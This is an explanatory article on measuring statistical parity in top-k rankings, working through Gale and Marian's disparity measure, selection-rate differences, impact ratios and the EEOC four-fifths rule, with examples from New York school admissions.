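# Statistical parity in top-k rankings: measuring the gap between selected and unselected groups

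## Rankings, cut-offs and protected attributes

Statistical parity holds when the selected people have the same make-up, by income or sex or race, as the pool they came from. Many selections start with a ranking, in which somebody scores the pool, sorts it, and gives the outcome, such as a school place or a job interview, to the top k items. If poor applicants are 30% of a school's pool and 20% of its intake, the ranking falls short of parity. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (Gale and Marian, 2023) measures the shortfall as the distance between the selected and unselected items on the attributes of concern, where zero means parity.

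### How a cut-off makes two sets

Eight of New York City's public high schools admit students solely by their score on the Specialized High Schools Admissions Test. According to *Specialized High Schools*, NYC Public Schools' guide for families, offers go out in descending order of score, and each student gets a seat at their highest-ranked school that still has room. In the 2026 round, the lowest score that won a ninth-grade seat at Stuyvesant High School was 561. This was the score at which the seats ran out, not a pass mark set in advance, so a student with 561 would have missed out in a stronger year.

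The *pool* is the set of all N items to be ranked. "Items" can be colleges, restaurants or websites as well as people. The *top-k selection* is the k highest-ranked items, which count as receiving the outcome. The *selection fraction*, s, is k divided by N.

Most scores combine several measurements. Gale and Marian write the score of an object o as f(o), a function of the object's attributes. In their work on New York admissions, they use 0.55 times the student's average grade plus 0.45 times the average state test result, a formula modelled on those of several real high schools. The cut-off T is the k-th highest value of f in the pool. Barring ties, everyone who scores T or higher is selected.

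Because the cut-off T depends on the pool, the same score can be high enough for selection in one pool and too low in another. *Explaining Monotonic Ranking Functions* (Gale and Marian, 2021) gives an example that selects the top 50 objects from artificial pools of 1,000. Each object's score is the unweighted average of two measurements, X and Y. When both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, T is about 0.84. When X instead follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, T falls to 0.76. An object with a score of 0.80 is therefore selected from the second pool but not the first.

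Rankings need a rule for ties. The same paper describes a New York school with about 100 seats and 1,800 applicants, which gave up to 35 points for grades, 35 for state tests and 30 for attendance and punctuality. So many applicants had the full 100 points that the school admitted only from among them, by lottery. An applicant with three absences got 12 points for attendance, while one with two absences got 15, and losing those three points was enough to rule an applicant out. For its screened programmes, NYC Public Schools now sorts applicants into broad groups by their average seventh-grade marks (for fall 2026, 94.33 puts a student in the top 15% citywide), admits one group after another, and uses random numbers to choose within the group where the seats run out.

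### Attributes in the score and attributes under check

A *fairness attribute* is a property on which someone checks the outcome for disparity, whether or not the ranking uses it. Suppose a school ranks applicants on grades and mathematics tests. It can check for disparity in mathematics scores, which the ranking uses, or in English scores or gender, which it does not. The check needs only the list of admitted students and each applicant's value on the attribute, so an outsider can run it without knowing the scoring formula.

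An attribute left out of the score can still affect the result. The 0.55/0.45 formula omits whether a student is still learning English, but it includes English grades and an English test, on which such students tend to do worse. Attendance points may similarly disadvantage a child who misses school to look after a younger child. An attribute can also affect selection without changing the score. New York's screened programmes group students by grades alone, but they reserve some seats for students with disabilities and fill those seats in the usual group order.

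A *protected group* is the set of items that share a value of a fairness attribute and whose treatment is in question. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) say that members share a characteristic that "cannot be targeted for discrimination", such as race, gender or disability status in the US. Gale and Marian use the term more loosely. They count low-income students as a protected group because someone wants to know how the ranking treats them, whether or not the law protects them.

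Some fairness attributes are binary, such as whether a student qualifies as low-income, and can be recorded as 1 or 0. Race has several categories, but each can become its own yes/no question. Household income is continuous, and so is the Economic Need Index in Gale and Marian's New York data, which is the percentage of students at a child's school who have an economic need. A continuous attribute has no protected group until someone chooses a cut-off. New York labels a school high-poverty if its index is at least 60%, so a check that used only that label would treat schools at 59% and 5% the same. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) consider only categorical attributes because they knew of no fair-ranking work on continuous ones. Gale and Marian's measure uses averages, so it can handle both categorical and continuous attributes.

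### The running example

Suppose a school has 1,000 applicants for 100 places. Applicants from low-income families make up 300 of the 1,000 (30%) and get 20 of the places (20%). The percentages come from Gale and Marian's illustration, and the head counts are added to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Low-income | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Unselected | 280 | 620 | 900 |
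| Pool | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The selection fraction is s = 100/1,000 = 0.1. The protected group's share of the pool is p = 300/1,000 = 0.30, its share of the selected is q = 20/100 = 0.20, and its share of the unselected is u = 280/900, or about 0.311. The value of u is much closer to p than q is because the unselected make up nine-tenths of the pool. Even if the school had admitted no low-income applicants, u would have been only 300/900, or about 0.333.

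Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe statistical parity, also called demographic parity, as the property that the people who receive a decision have the same demographics as the population as a whole. For the school, that means 30 of the 100 admitted students are low-income. Parity then also holds among the 900 rejected applicants, of whom 270, or 30%, are low-income.

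Yang and Stoyanovich define statistical parity for rankings as requiring that membership in a protected group not influence an item's position in the output. This is more demanding than parity at a cut-off because it covers the order of the whole list as well as who is selected. For example, if parity at the cut-off requires 30 low-income students among 100 admitted, a school could meet it with all 30 ranked at the bottom of the 100.

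Under either wording, the reason for a gap doesn't matter. *hyperFA*IR* (2025), a paper on rankings of small candidate pools, starts from a looser idea of a fair ranking, in which protected attributes do not "unjustifiably" influence who is ranked where. Under that definition, someone could defend a gap by explaining it. Under statistical parity, a shortfall of ten low-income students counts the same whether it comes from a biased test or from real differences in preparation. Critics of parity object partly to this disregard for causes, and Dwork and colleagues did not regard parity as sufficient for fairness.

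### Why a ranking needs its own treatment

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns classification, where a program gives each case a label such as "approve" or "refuse" independently of the others. Ranking lacks this independence, which Zehlike and colleagues call the crucial difference, because a rank is a position relative to other items and one candidate's outcome depends on everybody else's. A lender with a fixed credit threshold and enough money could approve every applicant if they all met it, but Stuyvesant has limited places and could not admit every applicant however well they all did.

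Yang and Stoyanovich note that outcomes in a ranking are better or worse rather than simply good or bad. For example, a place in the top 5 is at least as good as a place in the top 10. A cut-off restores a yes/no outcome but treats the first and the hundredth item alike if both are selected. This matters little in school admissions, where both students get the same kind of place. It matters a lot for a page of search results, and *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) accordingly treats fairness in rankings as partly a matter of how visibility is distributed across positions.

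When the number of places is fixed and all of them are filled, selecting more people from a disadvantaged group necessarily means selecting fewer from the others, as Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness*. Even a bank, which in principle can keep lending as long as people repay, has a limited amount to lend in a given period. The US Supreme Court majority relied on the same reasoning when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), writing, "College admissions are zero-sum."

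In the running example, if the school fills exactly 100 places, parity means that ten more low-income applicants get in and ten other applicants, who would have had a place, do not. The school could also reach parity by changing the number of places. If it kept its 80 other students and added 14 low-income ones, it would have 34 out of 114, just under 30%. Goethals and colleagues remark that extra resources for the disadvantaged group are a common political solution, because nobody has to give anything up. The school could instead keep its 20 low-income students, admit only 47 others and leave 33 seats empty. Hardly anyone would want that, and Goethals and colleagues count deliberately unused places as a form of "leveling down", meaning equality that comes from making some people worse off.

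Scarcity also magnifies the effect of flaws in the score. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) separates predicting how much a student would benefit from deciding who gets a slot, and warns that when the resource is very limited and the predictions are uncertain, gaps in prediction quality between groups can become large gaps in allocation. Suppose a test is less informative about one group, so a model gives most of that group's members middling scores. Even if both groups have the same average score, few members of that group will reach the top tenth. The same flaw might have little effect on the gap if half the pool got a place.

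### Where such lists decide something

School and university admissions are the most familiar case. In Zehlike and colleagues' example, an admissions officer interviews the top four candidates in ranked order, so only those four get an interview. Employers shortlist similarly, increasingly with software. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) described claims that Workday's AI-powered human resources software had unlawfully screened out job applicants at other firms. Lenders, grant-makers and authorities that allocate vaccines or public housing also use rankings. Search engines rank pages, and the cut-off is wherever the reader stops scrolling.

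The number of places, k, is not always known when candidates are ranked. A sports federation that sends its ten best athletes to a regional competition knows k beforehand, but many New York high schools do not. A matching algorithm combines their lists with students' preferences, so a school learns only afterwards how far down its list it admitted students.

On some lists, people want to avoid being selected. Tax authorities and insurers may rank cases by the likelihood of fraud. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants by their estimated risk of reoffending, to assist with bail and sentencing decisions. Its scores run from 1 to 10 and show which tenth of a comparison population the defendant falls in. The score is therefore a rank, although Gale and Marian observe that people often mistake it for an absolute measure of risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica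 used records from Broward County, Florida, to argue that the program was unfair to Black Americans, among others. Those records have since become a standard test case for fairness methods.

Shares are calculated the same way on a risk list, but selection may be a harm instead of a benefit. If the 1,000 applicants were defendants and the 100 selected were those the court flagged as dangerous, a protected group with 30% of the pool and 20% of the flagged would be at an advantage, and the other defendants would be more likely to complain of unfairness. Selection is still a benefit on some risk lists, such as when a hospital ranks patients by risk to decide who sees a specialist first. If low-income patients make up 30% of that pool, 20 of them among the 100 selected is again too few.

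## The gap between the average selected and the average unselected item

The counts in the running example cover one attribute at a time, but a school may want to check income, disability and fluency in English together. Gale and Marian designed their 2021 measure, disparity, to cover several attributes at once and to be understandable to school administrators without statistical training.

### From applicants to a vector

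Each fairness attribute can be treated as an axis on a graph, and each applicant as a point whose coordinates are the applicant's values on those attributes. If low income is the only attribute, all 1,000 applicants are at either 0 or 1 on a line. Two attributes place them on a plane. Four attributes need a four-dimensional space, which can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

The centroid of a set of points is their average position, computed separately on each axis. The *disparity vector* is the centroid of the selected items minus the centroid of the pool, with one number per attribute. For a yes/no attribute, that number is q − p, because the average of ones and zeros is the share of ones. In the running example, the pool averages 0.30 on low income and the selected items average 0.20, so the disparity is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10.

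A negative number means that the group has a smaller share of the selection than of the pool, and a positive number means a larger one. In New York school data, the same admission formulas give low-income students a value well below zero and girls a value of about +0.12. The sign depends on which value of the attribute is coded as 1. If the school had coded "not low-income" as 1, the same admissions list would score +0.10. In their own illustration, Gale and Marian subtract 20% from 30% and report a disparity of 0.1, although their definition gives −0.1. Their tables of results follow the definition.

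For a yes/no attribute, the size of the disparity is the share of the selected set that would have to change to reach parity, as Gale and Marian explain in the 2024 version of their second paper. With 100 places, a disparity of −0.10 means that ten places would have to pass from other applicants to low-income ones. Each replacement raises q by 1/k, here 0.01, and leaves p unchanged because the pool stays the same, so ten replacements close the gap exactly. This reading assumes a fixed number of places.

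An amount such as income must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gale and Marian take a population with incomes between $0 and $200,000. The average is $40,000, or 0.2 on the new scale, and the average among the selected is $100,000, or 0.5, so the disparity is 0.3, or $60,000. A higher ceiling than $200,000 would shrink the 0.3 but not the $60,000. A positive disparity in income means that the selected are richer, so it indicates the same kind of unfairness as a negative disparity in low-income status.

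For a continuous attribute such as income, the disparity gives only the smallest share of the selected group that would have to change to close the gap, and the true share may be much larger. Replacing 30% of the selected would close the income gap only if every replacement exchanged someone with an income of $200,000 for someone with no income. If each replacement exchanged someone with $100,000 for someone with $40,000, the school would have to replace its entire intake.

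### The length of the vector

To summarize the disparities across several attributes in one number, Gale and Marian use the length of the disparity vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared disparities. With one attribute, the length is the absolute value of the disparity, which is 0.10 for the school in the running example.

The 2021 paper illustrates this by plotting candidates by average interview score and wealth, each running from 0 to 1. A black cross marks the centroid of the pool and a blue cross the centroid of the selected candidates, so the disparity vector is the arrow from the black cross to the blue one. The plots show three ways of selecting candidates.

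| Who gets in | Gap in interview score | Gap in wealth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates high on both | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Candidates scattered over the whole plot | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Candidates high on either, or on both | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The paper's text gives the vector for the "either, or both" selection as (0.19, 0.11), which repeats the numbers for candidates high on both. The plot's (0.19, 0.15) must be correct, because only that pair has a length of 0.24, and Gale and Marian say this selection has the highest wealth disparity of the three.

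The lengths clearly show that the scattered selection is closest to the pool, but they are less helpful for comparing the other two. Those lengths are nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.24, even though one wealth gap is more than a third larger than the other, because the gap in interview score accounts for most of both lengths. A school that interviews its candidates presumably means to prefer those who interview well, but the formula for length counts intended and unwanted gaps alike. Whoever computes it therefore has to decide beforehand which attributes to include, and correlated attributes add a further complication.

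A centroid also doesn't measure spread, so Gale and Marian use a separate measure of diversity. It compares how far the selected candidates lie from their own centroid with how far the pool lies from its centroid. A value of 1 means the selection is as varied as the pool. The "high on both" selection scores 0.83, the scattered one 0.99 and the "either, or both" one 1.24, so the selection with the largest disparity is also the most diverse of the three. A school can therefore admit a varied group of students who are, on average, richer than its applicants.

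### Pool or unselected?

In their paper on compensating for disparity, Gale and Marian describe the measure as the difference between the average selected object and the average *unselected* object, but their formula subtracts the average of the whole pool, including the selected objects. The worked examples and results all match the formula. This inconsistency appears in both the 2023 and 2024 versions. The 2021 paper does not have it, because it compares the selection with the underlying distribution from the start.

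The two versions are closely related. The pool consists of the selected items, which are a fraction s of it, and the unselected items, which are the remaining 1 − s. Its average is therefore a weighted average of theirs:

p = s·q + (1 − s)·u

Subtracting both sides from q gives

q − p = q − s·q − (1 − s)·u = (1 − s)(q − u)

The quantity on the left is the disparity, and q − u is the *selected–unselected gap*. In the running example, the gap is 0.20 − 0.311 = −0.111, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the disparity of −0.100. The derivation does not require a yes/no attribute. If the selected people in the income example were a tenth of the population, the others would average $33,333 and the gap would be $66,667. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives the $60,000 disparity that Gale and Marian report. Because the factor 1 − s is the same for every attribute, the disparity vector and the gap vector point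 in the same direction and differ only in length.

As long as at least one item is unselected, the two versions have the same sign and reach zero together. If two rankings of one pool are cut at the same k, the same ranking is further from parity under both versions. At a selection fraction of 5%, the versions differ in size by 5%, which is too small to matter much.

The choice between the two versions matters more when most of the pool is selected. Suppose the school had 900 places for its 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the 100 it rejected were low-income. The remaining 250 low-income applicants would make up 27.8% of the intake against 30% of the pool, a disparity of −0.022. The selected–unselected gap would be 0.278 − 0.50 = −0.222, ten times as large. Both are correct. The disparity is small because the school would reach parity by giving only 20 of its 900 places to low-income applicants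 instead of others. The gap is large because half the rejected students are low-income, which may be what their parents notice. When programmes admit very different fractions of their applicants, the two versions are likely to disagree about which programme is worse.

For most purposes the pool version is more convenient. It needs only two shares, which a journalist or a parent can often get, while calculating u also requires the number of people in the pool and the number selected. The pool version is also easier to read as a number of places. Ten replacements close the selected–unselected gap too, because each one raises q by 1/100 and lowers u by 1/900, but that number is hard to see from −0.111.

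*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* describes statistical parity in the top k as a comparison of group proportions there with proportions in the population, but its formula subtracts one group's selection rate from another's. The school admits 20 of 300 low-income applicants (6.7%) and 80 of the 700 others (11.4%), so the formula gives −0.048. This difference is also zero at parity. The same admissions list can therefore have a "parity gap" of −0.100, −0.111 or −0.048, and a published figure is hard to use without its formula.

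### How large the number can get

Gale and Marian write that a disparity of −1 means the attribute is present only in the population, and 1 that it is present only in the "protected set", by which they evidently mean the selected set. But an attribute can be absent from the selected set and still have a disparity close to 0. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants, or 2%, use a wheelchair, and the school admits none of them. Then q = 0 and p = 0.02, so the disparity is −0.02.

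Since q cannot fall below zero, the disparity cannot fall below −p. It also cannot exceed 1 − p. If the school admitted all 20 wheelchair users, none would be left among the unselected, but the disparity would be only 0.20 − 0.02 = +0.18. The disparity can never reach −1 or 1. A value of −1 would require a group that makes up the whole pool but has no members in the selection, which is impossible because the selection comes from the pool. The disparity can come close to −1, though. If 990 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to a group and the school filled ten places with the ten who did not, it would be −0.99.

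The statement about −1 and 1 is closer to correct for the selected–unselected gap, which may be where it came from. That gap reaches −1 when every unselected item belongs to the group and no selected item does. Excluding the group from the selection isn't enough to produce −1 here either. When no wheelchair users are selected, the gap is −20/900, or −0.022.

In 2021 Gale and Marian correctly noted that English learners were about 11% of New York's students and 4% of those in one better-off school district, and that these shares capped the disparity. For one school's formula, the English-learner disparity was −0.107 when the top 5% came from the whole city and −0.036 when the top 10% came from the district. Comparing these figures directly can mislead, because subtracting the size of each disparity from its cap leaves English learners at under 1% of the selection in both cases. The district's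 disparity is about a third the size of the city's because the district had a smaller share of English learners to leave out.

Yang and Stoyanovich also start from the difference between a group's share at the top and its share overall, but they rescale their measures so that the worst value is 1. The simplest way to do this is to divide by p. The wheelchair users, who were shut out, would then score −1, and the low-income applicants in the running example would score −0.33, since they hold a third fewer places than parity would give them. Gale and Marian would probably object. They criticise the impact ratio, another relative measure, for overstating bias against small groups, and they see it as a strength of their own measure that it reflects how many students a disparity affects.

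They have a point if the question is how much of an intake is wrong, which in the wheelchair case is two places in a hundred. But the 20 applicants lost every chance they had. The disparity cannot capture both, and a simple remedy is to print p beside it so that readers can see how large it could have been.

### What the measure finds in New York

Gale and Marian apply the measure to the records of about 80,000 New York seventh-graders a year, for 2016–17 and 2017–18. They use seventh grade because the city's high schools rank students on their marks from that year. They score students with the 0.55/0.45 mix of grades and state tests described earlier and select the top 5%.

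This selection is simulated. The researchers did not know who had applied where or who had received an offer, so they ranked all the city's seventh-graders. The figures therefore describe the formula's effect across the city, and the gap could be quite different at a school whose applicants differ from the city's students.

| Attribute | Disparity, 2016–17 | Disparity, 2017–18 | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
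| Low-income | −0.252 | −0.240 | about 70% |
| English learner | −0.106 | −0.105 | about 11% |
| Special education | −0.191 | −0.191 | roughly 20% |
| Economic need at the student's school | −0.176 | −0.179 | (an average, so no share) |
| Length of the vector | 0.377 | 0.370 | |

Low-income students are about 70% of the pool, so a disparity of −0.252 puts them at about 45% of the selection. If the top 5% is some 4,000 students, about 1,000 more places would have to go to low-income students to match their share of the pool. Gale and Marian describe low-income students as appearing "25% less" in the selection. This understates the drop, which is 25 percentage points, or more than a third of their 70% share. Measured against the unselected students instead of the whole pool, the gap would be −0.265.

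The English-learner disparity, −0.106, is less than half as large, but it is close to its minimum. With a pool share of 11%, English learners got under half a percent of the places. That pool share is a little uncertain. The NYC Independent Budget Office counted 12.5% of seventh-graders in traditional public schools as English learners in 2015–16, the year before, and with that share they would have had about 2% of the places.

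Special education is similar. According to NYU Steinhardt, about 19% of New York City students have an individualized education program, a formal plan for special-education services. The share in this data must be slightly higher, because a disparity of −0.191 requires a pool share of at least 19.1%. The 2021 paper gives −0.204 for the top 0.5% under the same formula, so the share must be at least 20.4%. If it is not much above that, students in special education took only one or two of every hundred places in the selection with the −0.191 disparity.

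The order of the table depends on the measure. Low-income students have the largest disparity, but it is about 36% of their worst possible score, while the disparities for English learners and students in special education are both above 90% of theirs. A school system with money for one remedy would choose differently depending on which measure it used. Gale and Marian later bring all four disparities close to zero at once by adding points to the scores of disadvantaged students.

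The figure for economic need differs from the others because it is an average of school percentages, so it does not convert into a number of places. A value of −0.176 means that the selected students come from schools where the share of pupils in economic need is, on average, 17.6 percentage points lower than for the pool. A well-off child at a poor school also counts as high-need on this attribute, so it reflects students' schools more than their own circumstances.

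The low-income disparity is less certain than the later paper suggests. The 2021 paper applies the same formula to the top 5% of the city and reports −0.313, which would make low-income students 39% of the selection instead of 45%. The difference between the papers is about five times the change from one school year to the next, and neither paper explains it. The papers may have ranked different pools of students. The 2021 ranking kept only the 61,127 students with complete records, since some had left the system or opted out of tests, and the later paper does not give the number it ranked. But the English-learner and special-education disparities are nearly the same in both papers (−0.107 and −0.196 in 2021), so the cause may lie in the low-income records themselves. It seems safest to put the size of the low-income disparity between a quarter and a third.

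The lengths in the two papers are even further apart, 0.629 in the 2021 paper and 0.377 in the other, because the 2021 vector also includes sex, grades and test scores. The selected students are far ahead on grades and tests. On the three attributes that both papers cover (low income, English learner and special education), the lengths are 0.38 and 0.33.

New York has since moved to the grade-based groups, or tiers, described earlier. Chalkbeat's *How the NYC high school admissions process sorts kids* (2024) reports that the city stopped using state test scores in high school admissions during the pandemic. *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that nearly 130 programmes now screen students on their marks. The measure can still be applied to the new system by treating the top tier as the selected set. In the figures that Chalkbeat obtained, Black and Latino students were 64% of applicants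 and 33% of the top tier, a disparity of −0.31. English learners were 13% of applicants and 1% of the top tier, a disparity of −0.12, where the worst possible score is −0.13. Dropping the English test removed one obvious obstacle for English learners, but few of them reach the top tier, and their English grades still count.

The disparity is different when calculated on offers, because a place in the top tier is not an offer. Black and Latino students received 28% of offers at the city's 27 most selective screened schools in 2020. Their share rose to 40% in 2022, after the city opened the top tier to anyone with an average of at least 85%, and fell to 35% after the city tightened the tier again. If they made up 64% of applicants throughout, the disparity went from −0.36 to −0.24 and then to −0.29.

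That condition matters because p can change as well as q. Low-income children made up 71% of the city's enrolment in 2016 and make up 73% now, according to Hong (2026), in *The achievement gaps in NYC's public schools, stat by stat*. If a formula had selected the same percentage of low-income students throughout those ten years, its disparity would have grown by two points.

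## Demographic parity in classification and in law

Most research on fairness in classification starts from each group's chance of being selected, and so do the US rules on hiring. A rejected applicant is more likely to ask about this chance than about the makeup of the selected group, which is what a school looks at when it compares its intake with its applicants.

### What chance did each group have?

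The *selection rate* of a group is the fraction of its members who get a place. In the running example it is 6.7% for low-income applicants, or one in 15, and 11.4% for the others, or roughly one in nine. In classification, *statistical parity* means that the rates are equal:

P(selected | low-income) = P(selected | not low-income)

The vertical bar means "given that the applicant is". *Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) gives this definition for a program that sorts cases into two classes, one of which people prefer.

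The question about the list is whether P(low-income | selected) equals P(low-income), or q = p in the notation used so far. At exact parity, each condition guarantees the other. If a school admits 10% of each group from a pool of 300 low-income students and 700 others, the intake has 30 low-income students and 70 others, the same mix as the pool. Conversely, if 100 students are admitted in that mix, the school has admitted 10% of each group. Away from parity, the size of the gap depends on which condition is used to measure it, and the more unfair of two schools by one measure can be the less unfair by the other.

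When a school ranks applicants by marks, the 6.7% chance for low-income applicants is an average over the group, not any individual's chance. An applicant with top marks is certain to get in, and one with poor marks is certain not to. Dwork and colleagues also allow randomized classifiers, which give each person a probability of each outcome. A group's probabilities are then the averages over its members. An ordinary ranking is the special case in which every individual probability is 0 or 1.

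Exact equality is rare in practice, so Dwork and colleagues allow a tolerance. A classifier has statistical parity between two groups "up to bias ε" if the statistical distance between the groups' outcomes is at most ε. This distance, also called total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities for each outcome. Low-income applicants to the school are 4.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted and 4.8 points more likely to be rejected, so the distance is half of 0.048 + 0.048, or 0.048. With a yes/no outcome, the distance always equals the absolute difference in selection rates.

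When there are more than two outcomes, the distance captures differences that admission rates miss. Suppose the school also put 60 of the low-income applicants (20%) and 105 of the others (15%) on a waiting list. The two groups' rates would differ by 4.8 points for admission, 5.0 for the waiting list and 0.2 for outright rejection. The distance would be 0.050, which is the share of low-income applicants (15 of 300) whose outcomes would have to change for their group to match the other one.

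When places are few, a tolerance on selection rates can be much looser than it seems. If the school had only 30 places and gave them all to applicants who were not low-income, the selection rates would be 0% for low-income applicants and 4.3% for the others. A rule that allowed a difference of five percentage points would permit this.

A small difference in selection rates does not guarantee that the selected group is balanced. Dwork and colleagues overlook this in one of their propositions, which states that if a classifier has parity up to ε, the make-up of the group receiving any outcome is also balanced to within ε. Suppose a classifier admits ten people from one group of 500 and five from another group of 500. The selection rates are 2% and 1%, so ε is 0.01, but the intake splits 67% to 33%. The proposition's first part, which bounds the difference in rates, is correct, and so is the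 broader idea that exact parity makes a person's outcome uninformative about their group.

### Converting shares into rates

The conversion between the two kinds of gap takes a few lines. The protected group holds q·k of the k places and has p·N members in the pool. Since k/N is the selection fraction s, its selection rate is

q·k / (p·N) = s·q / p

and by the same argument the rate for everybody else is s(1 − q) / (1 − p). Subtracting the second expression from the first and putting both over a common denominator gives

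difference in selection rates = s(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

Dividing instead of subtracting gives the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate as a fraction of the comparison group's:

impact ratio = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

For the school, the difference in admission rates is 0.1 × (−0.10) / 0.21, or −4.8 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.14 / 0.24, or 0.58. Low-income applicants were a little more than half as likely to get in as other applicants.

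The selection fraction cancels out of the ratio. Somebody who knows only the group's share of the pool and its share of the places can work out the ratio, but needs the number of places and applicants as well to find the difference in rates. (The ratio can still move as the cut-off moves, because q does.)

The disparity and the ratio are calculated from the same two numbers but can give very different impressions. In every row of the table, 1,000 people apply for 100 places and the low-income group is ten places short of parity, so the disparity is −0.10.

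| Low-income applicants | Places they get | Their selection rate | Rate for the others | Difference (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 11.1% | −11.1 | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 11.4% | −4.8 | 0.58 |
| 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 12.5% | −4.2 | 0.67 |
| 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 20.0% | −11.1 | 0.44 |

In the top row, the group is missing ten places, which is all it should have had. When the group has 600 members, ten places are a sixth of its fair share. The ratio rises as the group grows, peaks at 0.67 when the group is a little over half the pool, and then falls. In the bottom row, the low-income group has lost only a ninth of its fair share, but the others are so few that ten extra places double their rate. The ratio depends on their gain as much as on the low-income group's loss.

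The two measures also disagree on real data. Chalkbeat's figures for New York's top admissions tier give a disparity of −0.31 for Black and Latino students and −0.12 for English learners, so the gap measured by places lost is more than twice as large for Black and Latino students. Applying the formula to the same percentages gives ratios of about 0.28 and 0.07. By this measure, English learners are much worse off, with about one-fourteenth of the selection rate of other students.

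### One covariance behind three gaps

The school's disparity (−0.100), its selected–unselected gap (−0.111) and its difference in selection rates (−0.048) each equal the covariance between the attribute and selection, scaled by a different factor.

Covariance measures whether two things tend to go up and down together. Give each applicant a value A for the attribute (1 if low-income, 0 if not) and a value Y for the outcome (1 if selected, 0 if not). The covariance is the average of A × Y minus the average of A times the average of Y. Only the selected contribute to the average of A × Y, because Y is zero for everybody else. That average is therefore s·q, and

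covariance = s·q − p·s = s(q − p)

The disparity is the covariance between the attribute and selection, divided by the selected fraction s. In the running example, 20 of the 1,000 applicants are both low-income and selected, a fraction of 0.02. If the attribute and selection were unrelated, this fraction would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The covariance is therefore 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, and dividing by s = 0.1 gives a disparity of −0.10.

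Dividing the same −0.01 by the variance of Y, s(1 − s) = 0.09, gives the selected–unselected gap of −0.111. Dividing it by the variance of A, p(1 − p) = 0.21, gives the difference in selection rates, −0.048. Both gaps are therefore regression slopes, the first from regressing the attribute A on the outcome Y and the second from regressing Y on A.

For a yes/no attribute and a yes/no outcome, a disparity of zero is equivalent to statistical parity, even though zero covariance is in general a weaker condition than independence. The totals in the two-by-two table are fixed, so one cell determines the other three, and only the table with equal selection rates has a disparity of zero. The same holds for an attribute with several categories, such as race, as long as the disparity is zero for every category.

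When the attribute is continuous, the disparity can be zero without demographic parity. Suppose that 200 of a school's 1,000 applicants come from families with an income of $10,000, 600 from families with $40,000 and 200 from families with $70,000, for an average of $40,000. The school admits 50 of the poorest applicants, 50 of the richest and nobody from the middle. The average family income of the admitted students is also $40,000, so the disparity is zero, although the admission rate is 25% for the poorest and richest groups and 0% for the middle group.

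Gale and Marian write that a disparity of zero indicates statistical parity, and they recommend the measure for continuous attributes. For a continuous attribute such as income, however, zero disparity means only that the averages match, which does not guarantee statistical parity. An easy safeguard is to split the range into bands and check each band as a yes/no attribute. In the example, the middle band would have a disparity of −0.60.

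### The four-fifths rule

US employment law used the ratio long before anyone studied fair rankings. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, has guidelines on employee selection whose wording dates from 1978. They generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 2024). A rate above that threshold generally does not count as such evidence.

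A low ratio does not decide a case. Under the guidelines, a hiring procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer can validate it, for example with data showing that people who do well on a test also do well in the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A departure from statistical parity can therefore require an employer to justify a procedure, but it does not create a legal duty to hire in proportion.

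If the school in the running example were an employer and its low-income applicants an ethnic group (the guidelines don't cover income), its ratio of 0.58 would fall well short of the guidelines' threshold. If the group received 25 of the 100 places, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would still fail. With 26 places the ratio would be 0.82 and the employer would pass, although the group would still be four places short of parity, a disparity of −0.04.

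The formula also gives the largest shortfall that the four-fifths rule permits. When there are just two groups, a group with share p of the pool needs at least 0.8p / (1 − 0.2p) of the places. The permitted shortfall is largest, at about 5.6 percentage points, when the group is slightly more than half the pool. For a group that makes up 2% of the pool, it is 0.4 points. A disparity of −0.10 therefore fails the rule at every group size, even though the corresponding ratios in the table above vary widely.

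With more than two groups, the formula has to change, because the guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, not with everyone else combined. A minority can therefore set the standard. The ratio between any two groups' selection rates is q/p for one group divided by q/p for the other.

The guidelines also list exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The agencies can also find adverse impact despite a high ratio if the employer discouraged one group from applying, since the few who did apply could have an excellent selection rate. A low ratio may not count as adverse impact if a recruiting drive aimed at a minority brought in many applicants unlike the employer's usual ones. Measures computed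 from a list of applicants, including the disparity, cannot detect either of these problems with the applicant pool on their own.

If an employer has not kept records of its selection rates, the agencies may infer adverse impact when a group's share of the jobs is smaller than its share of the relevant labour market. This compares q with p, using the labour market in place of the applicant pool.

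Hiring often has several stages, and under the guidelines the agencies first consider the overall outcome. If it shows no adverse impact, they will usually leave the individual stages alone. An employer whose written test rejects too many women could therefore avoid attention if its interviews favoured women, even though those who failed the test were never interviewed.

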